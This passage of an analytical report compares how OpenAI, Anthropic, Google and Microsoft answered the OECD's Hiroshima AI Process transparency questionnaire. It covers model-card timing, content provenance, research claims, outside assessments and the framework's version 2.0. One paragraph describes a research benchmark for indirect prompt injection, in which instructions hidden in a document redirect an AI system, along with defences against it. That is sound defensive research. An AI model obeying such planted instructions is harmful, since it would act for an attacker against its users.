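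The six-page card appeared on 16 April, two days before Google's filing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager" on X, Kahn and Nolan reported. He suggested that it lacked red-teaming results either because Google had not finished its tests or because it had decided to withhold the results until the full release. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", and said that a more detailed report would follow the final version.

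Google had set out this policy two days before its filing, in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It said it would publish one detailed technical report for each model family, with the next to come after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. This is almost exactly what question 3a asks for. Yet in the filing, Google wrote only that it publishes cards and reports "regularly", and used the older Gemini 1.5 as its example.

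The dispute is about what counts as a release. Google's defence is reasonable if a preview is an extended test, and this one had some limits on use. But the public already had access, and Google was promoting the model to American college students. People face a model's risks once they can use it, whatever the company calls the stage. Still, the Code's commitment, as Nolan and Kahn quote it, sets no deadline, so Google could publish weeks after a release without clearly breaking it.

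Google DeepMind's list of its model cards, *Model cards*, shows an update to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card on 27 June. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) also dates a longer report to late June. It reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timeline, and to name its outside testers. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. In April it had not answered Fortune's questions about whether the institute had tested the model.

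### Marking AI-generated content

Three of the companies describe two techniques for showing where content came from. The first is signed metadata, which is information attached to a file that records how and when someone made or changed it, with a cryptographic signature that makes tampering evident. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft hold leading positions in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains the main standard for this metadata. The second is a watermark, either a visible mark or a hidden signal within the content itself.

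Microsoft best explains why a company might want both metadata and watermarks. Metadata carries more information, but a file can lose it. The invisible watermarks that Microsoft added to DALL·E images in its Azure service in September 2024 are designed to survive resizing and cropping, and can help recover the lost metadata. Microsoft gives no figures for how often this works, and was still studying how well the various techniques withstand attack.

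OpenAI adds signed metadata to images and videos from DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and Sora. It puts hidden watermarks in audio from Voice Engine, its custom voice tool, and visible ones on Sora videos. It warns that metadata only helps if other companies adopt it too. Google has the widest watermarking coverage of the three. Its SynthID tool began with images and audio and now also marks text and video from the Gemini app. Google has released the text version as open source. Google calls these techniques "nascent and case-specific" but, like the others, does not report how often its detector misses a watermark or finds one that isn't there.

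Anthropic answers the question on provenance by referring to its Transparency Hub, but it answers the related question, 5a, directly. It tells people when they sign up that Claude is an AI, and reminds them during conversations that Claude can make mistakes. OpenAI adds a rule that developers who build on its models must tell people they are talking to an AI unless that is obvious.

Microsoft devotes much of its provenance answer to the 2024 elections. It argues that generative AI did not play the central role people had feared in undermining them, partly because governments, nonprofits and companies took precautions. That may be right, but Microsoft offers no evidence that the precautions were responsible.

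### Research and social benefits

The research answers in section 6 list many projects but few results. The table shows the main figures each company gives for safety research and provenance.

| Company | Amounts and counts | Measured results |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits for a US research programme; 38 grants; 24 outside fellows in 13 collaborations | Accuracy of a tool for writing prompts |
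| Google | More than 300 papers on responsible AI; a $10 million AI Safety Fund with partners | None |
| OpenAI | A $2 million fund with Microsoft for AI education | None |
| Anthropic | None | None |

The $10 million is the initial size of a fund that Google created with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, and Google does not state its own contribution. OpenAI and Microsoft both list the same $2 million fund, so adding up the companies' totals would count it twice. Google does not say when its count of 300 papers begins, which makes the number hard to compare with anything.

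Microsoft gives the fullest account of its research. One team borrows from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure contested ideas. It argues that evaluators should define a concept precisely before designing a test for it. Otherwise, two tests of the same risk may measure different things. Other researchers built a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the AI system will read. They found two promising defences: helping the model distinguish the user's request from outside content, and explicitly reminding it not to follow instructions in that content. Microsoft does not report how much either defence helped.

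The only numerical experimental result comes from PromptWizard, a Microsoft tool that automatically improves the instructions people give to a model. Its average accuracy fell from 87% to 81.9% when it had five examples to learn from instead of 25. The result is useful to developers but has little to do with safety.

OpenAI links to specific studies, including work on explaining what individual parts of a model do, and mentions grants to outside researchers without giving amounts. When asked about research collaborations on safety and security (6c), it refers the reader to its answer on content provenance, which covers only a small part of the subject. Its answer on socio-economic and environmental risks (6d) leaves out the environment. Google cites research on the lifetime emissions of its AI chips, while Microsoft writes mostly about how AI can help with sustainability. Anthropic answers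 all four research questions by referring the reader to other material.

Section 7, on social benefits, reads more like publicity, and its figures are too different to compare. Google has committed $120 million to AI education and training, and says its flood warnings help protect more than 460 million people. OpenAI supports eight nonprofits through an accelerator programme, and Anthropic again refers to its hub. Microsoft is the easiest to hold to a target. It aimed to extend internet access to 250 million people by 2025 and had reached just over 96 million when it filed its report.

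## How outside observers judged the filings

No known study scores the four filings individually. Researchers have looked for patterns across all the filings, surveyed possible readers and interviewed people who wrote the answers. Others have graded the same companies, but on different evidence. This work explains the weaknesses of the 2025 round well but helps much less in deciding which of the four companies did best.

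### What researchers found in the answers

The OECD itself published the first full analysis, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. It covered the 20 filings available by then. According to the OECD's announcement of the study, larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly in assessing risks to society as a whole. Few organisations beyond some of the large firms used watermarks, signed metadata or similar provenance tools.

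The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* lists ten main findings. Most organisations tell users about AI through their policies and the design of their products, even where they have no technical way of marking content. Companies that serve consumers publish system cards or model cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. Many filers work with academics and governments, but their contact with civil society is less developed.

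These findings put the four companies among the more advanced filers but do not distinguish between them. The OECD also wrote that many organisations are developing "increasingly sophisticated" methods. There was no earlier round of filings to compare, so evidence of that trend must come from the companies' own descriptions. The OECD does not check those descriptions, and because it runs the scheme, it has an interest in showing that the scheme is useful.

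Bogen and colleagues, mainly from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, were more critical. They read 24 filings and found that even the relatively detailed answers were mostly high-level and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. The filings described red-teaming and safety tests but rarely gave the error rates or benchmark results that readers would need to judge whether the tests worked. This largely applies to the filings from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and even Microsoft's figures are mostly counts of activity.

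Bogen and colleagues attribute thin answers partly to the many questions that invite little more than a yes. On privacy, for example, companies tended to say that they had policies but gave little detail on how they obscure personal information in training data or stop a model from revealing what users have typed. The wording helps explain why all four companies gave some thin answers, but it cannot explain the differences between them, because they all answered the same questions.

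The study claims that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail even when they have the capacity to say more, and that they prefer to send readers to documents they manage themselves. Anthropic is the only clear case among the four by length, since the other three filings are among the five longest. The claim fits better when judged by which details a company gave. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all wrote at length about their safety frameworks without giving the test results that would move a model from one risk level to the next.

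Bogen and colleagues describe several types of filer but do not say which type each large developer belongs to. The matches below are inferences from the filings.

| Type of filer | Closest match | Reason for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer with long answers on governance that rely on its own frameworks and system cards | OpenAI | The study gives "preparedness frameworks" as an example, and OpenAI's policy has that name |
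| Model developer with short, uniform answers that point to outside links | Anthropic | 33 of its 39 answers are only references |
| Enterprise technology company with detailed technical answers on safety teams, automated testing and standards | Microsoft | It describes an automated testing pipeline and wrote the longest filing |

Google is harder to classify. It sells business software and cloud services, as Microsoft does, and describes its tests of advanced models in some detail. But it is often vague about how its policies work in practice, which is closer to the first type.

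Bogen and colleagues also advise companies that rely on links to answer in the form itself, even if that means copying text from elsewhere, and to briefly explain any link they include. They reason that a filing is a snapshot of one period, and that a linked page can change or disappear. This has since happened with Anthropic's Transparency Hub. The researchers also suggest points that a good answer on risk might cover, such as who can decide in a high-risk situation, whether safety teams are independent of product teams, and whether the board has oversight.

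Alongside the filings, Bogen and colleagues drew on interviews and 110 survey responses. About half of the respondents knew of the questionnaire but not in detail. The team recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation, so the result does not represent the AI industry or the public. The team asked what information would help an organisation choose whom to work with, but did not ask anyone to rate a company (the survey questions are in an annex).

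Google and Microsoft, two of the four companies, are unrestricted donors to Brookings, the institution behind the study, as is Amazon. Brookings discloses this at the end of the report and says the donations did not influence the findings. One author, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. The authors also thank Amanda Craig, a senior policy director at Microsoft, for feedback. These ties do not seem to have softened the criticism much, since it is blunt. Still, the study names TELUS Digital and Data Privacy and AI when it describes their filings, but does not name the large developers, which most readers would want to compare.

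### Why companies filed

Interviews with the people who drafted the answers help to explain why the filings differ so much. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on video interviews with 11 of the first 19 filers, held in April and May 2025 and lasting 30 to 45 minutes each. Seven were Japanese companies and four were American: Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Salesforce. The researchers also contacted Anthropic, whose approach most needs explaining, but no interview took place.

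The interviewees had five kinds of reader in mind:

- international bodies such as the OECD and the G7
- governments and regulators
- business customers and technical partners
- the general public, including shareholders and job-seekers
- their own employees

Ema and colleagues suggest that some of the variation in the filings' length and content may come from writing for different readers. A filing for business customers tends to be technical because they may use it to decide what to buy, while one for the public needs plain explanations and familiar examples. Interviewees had also noticed the variation, and some wanted a word or page limit because long reports are hard to read. Many said that the purpose of some questions was unclear and that they did not know how much detail the OECD expected.

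Ema and colleagues recommend that each filing begin by naming its intended reader. This would take companies almost no effort and would make a short or promotional answer easier to interpret. The researchers kept the interview replies anonymous, so the interviews do not show which readers OpenAI, Google or Microsoft had in mind. The interviewees also spoke as individuals, not for their companies, and in a few cases the only person available worked at a company's Japanese branch.

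Many interviewees valued the work of preparing a filing, regardless of who would read it. Collecting the answers made departments talk to each other and agree on who was responsible for what. The OECD heard the same from several participants, who said the exercise clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. These accounts are plausible, but they come from organisations that chose to take part. Some interviewees mainly rearranged already published information, while others had to collect new data and prepare new documents. A company that mostly points to existing pages is likely to learn less from the process.

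The OECD and Microsoft also make a broader case for the scheme. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, argues that common reference points help spread good practice and reduce regulatory fragmentation. In the same announcement, Craig says the questionnaire can streamline reporting and help companies agree on what others expect them to disclose. One widely accepted form would save work for a company that faces a dozen requests for similar information.

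So far, filing saves companies only limited work on other reports. They can reuse the text elsewhere, but must still meet any legal duty to report. The disclaimer above the OECD's list of filings states that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* describes where the 2026 version of the questionnaire overlaps with the European Union's rules on AI and where it differs from them.

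### Whether to score the filings

Ema and colleagues have come closest to grading the filings. At a meeting at the University of Tokyo on 3 June 2025, they presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking to filers, Japanese officials and academics. Some participants objected strongly. The meeting's rules barred attributing remarks, so it is unclear whether any of the four companies was among the objectors.

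The objectors feared that simple scores would discourage companies from taking part in a voluntary scheme. The OECD also reports a concern that a ranking could penalise honesty, since a company that admits a weakness may score below one that keeps quiet. Ema and colleagues had drafted the ranking but came to share much of this caution. They cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. They would prefer assessments that take account of a company's industry and culture, with audits handled outside the scheme.

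Bogen and colleagues point out that filers may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. But a company with strong practices gains little from filing if readers cannot tell it apart from a weak one. Without any comparison, companies therefore lose one of the main incentives to file a good report.

The objection to scoring the filings themselves is stronger, because a company's filing can be better or worse than its practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades AI companies in six areas of safety. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five of the areas. Its filing was the shortest of the four, and a score for how fully each company answered the OECD would have put it last.

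OpenAI led the index in the sixth area, risk assessment, because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with various outside testers. Its filing was also the most concrete on red-teaming, which is consistent with the later grade. The institute's reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the companies that gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their AI between 2024 and 2026. The questionnaire has no section on military uses.

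The index has limits as a check on the filings. It appeared in July 2026, 15 months after the companies filed, and a lot had changed by then. The findings described here cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so they don't show how Microsoft, which wrote the most, compares. The grades are also expert judgements, not measurements. They show that length is a poor guide to safety, but not how well each company was doing what it described in April 2025.

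### Version 2.0 and the new filings

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is simpler, particularly for small and medium-sized firms, and covers newer technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft helped develop it through an informal OECD-led task force. Microsoft argued that nobody can properly assess progress if each organisation measures it differently.

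The new form responds to several of the complaints about the old one. The changes in the table come from the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

| Complaint about the 2025 round | Change in version 2.0 | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are hard to compare | Tick-boxes alongside open answers; each filer states whether it develops models, builds applications or deploys them | A tick does not show how well a company does something |
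| Filers are vague about how decisions work | A required question on who can approve a deployment, on what evidence and with what safeguards | Companies still choose how much to write |
| Filers give few measurements | Fields for the tools and metrics a company currently uses | The fields ask for the name of a metric, not the result |
| Nobody checks the answers | None | The OECD still publishes filings without verifying them |

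The question about deployment decisions may be the most useful change for comparing the four companies. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all left it unclear who could block a release. A company now has to say who has that authority or visibly avoid the question. It also has to explain how it defines the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable.

The tick-boxes can also reveal facts that companies previously left vague. A company that ticks independent red-teaming must say whether any national AI safety or security institute took part. In 2025, Google mentioned only an unnamed government body among its outside testers. A yes answer still would not show which model the institute tested or what it found.

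The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the first 31 organisations to file under version 2.0 build or deploy AI agents. Of those 26, 20 have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and the other six report none. Eight assess the whole system around the model, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. Countable answers make such gaps easier to see than the open questions of 2025, when it was often impossible to tell whether a company lacked a practice or had simply not mentioned it.

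Version 2.0 does much less about verification. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff were to check that an organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had supplied working links, but not whether its answers were true. The OECD could remove an organisation from its list of participants for acting out of line with its filing or knowingly giving inaccurate information, but if staff do not check the substance, someone else has to find any discrepancy. As a modest alternative, Bogen and colleagues had suggested that companies state which parts of a filing an outside auditor had reviewed, who did the review and what they found.

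All four companies appear to have filed again under the new version. The OECD's list includes an unnamed American entry that is almost certainly Google's, because Google's 2025 entry also lacks a name. Anthropic's new filing and the unnamed one are for the second quarter of 2026, while Microsoft's and OpenAI's are for the third. If the unnamed filing is Google's, 16 of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 have filed again, so readers can compare their answers over time. The change of format will complicate this, because a new detail may reflect a new question rather than a new practice.

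The OECD first set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for filings to count in its next full analysis. Its first article on the new round gives a later deadline of 15 January 2027, so the analysis will not appear before then.
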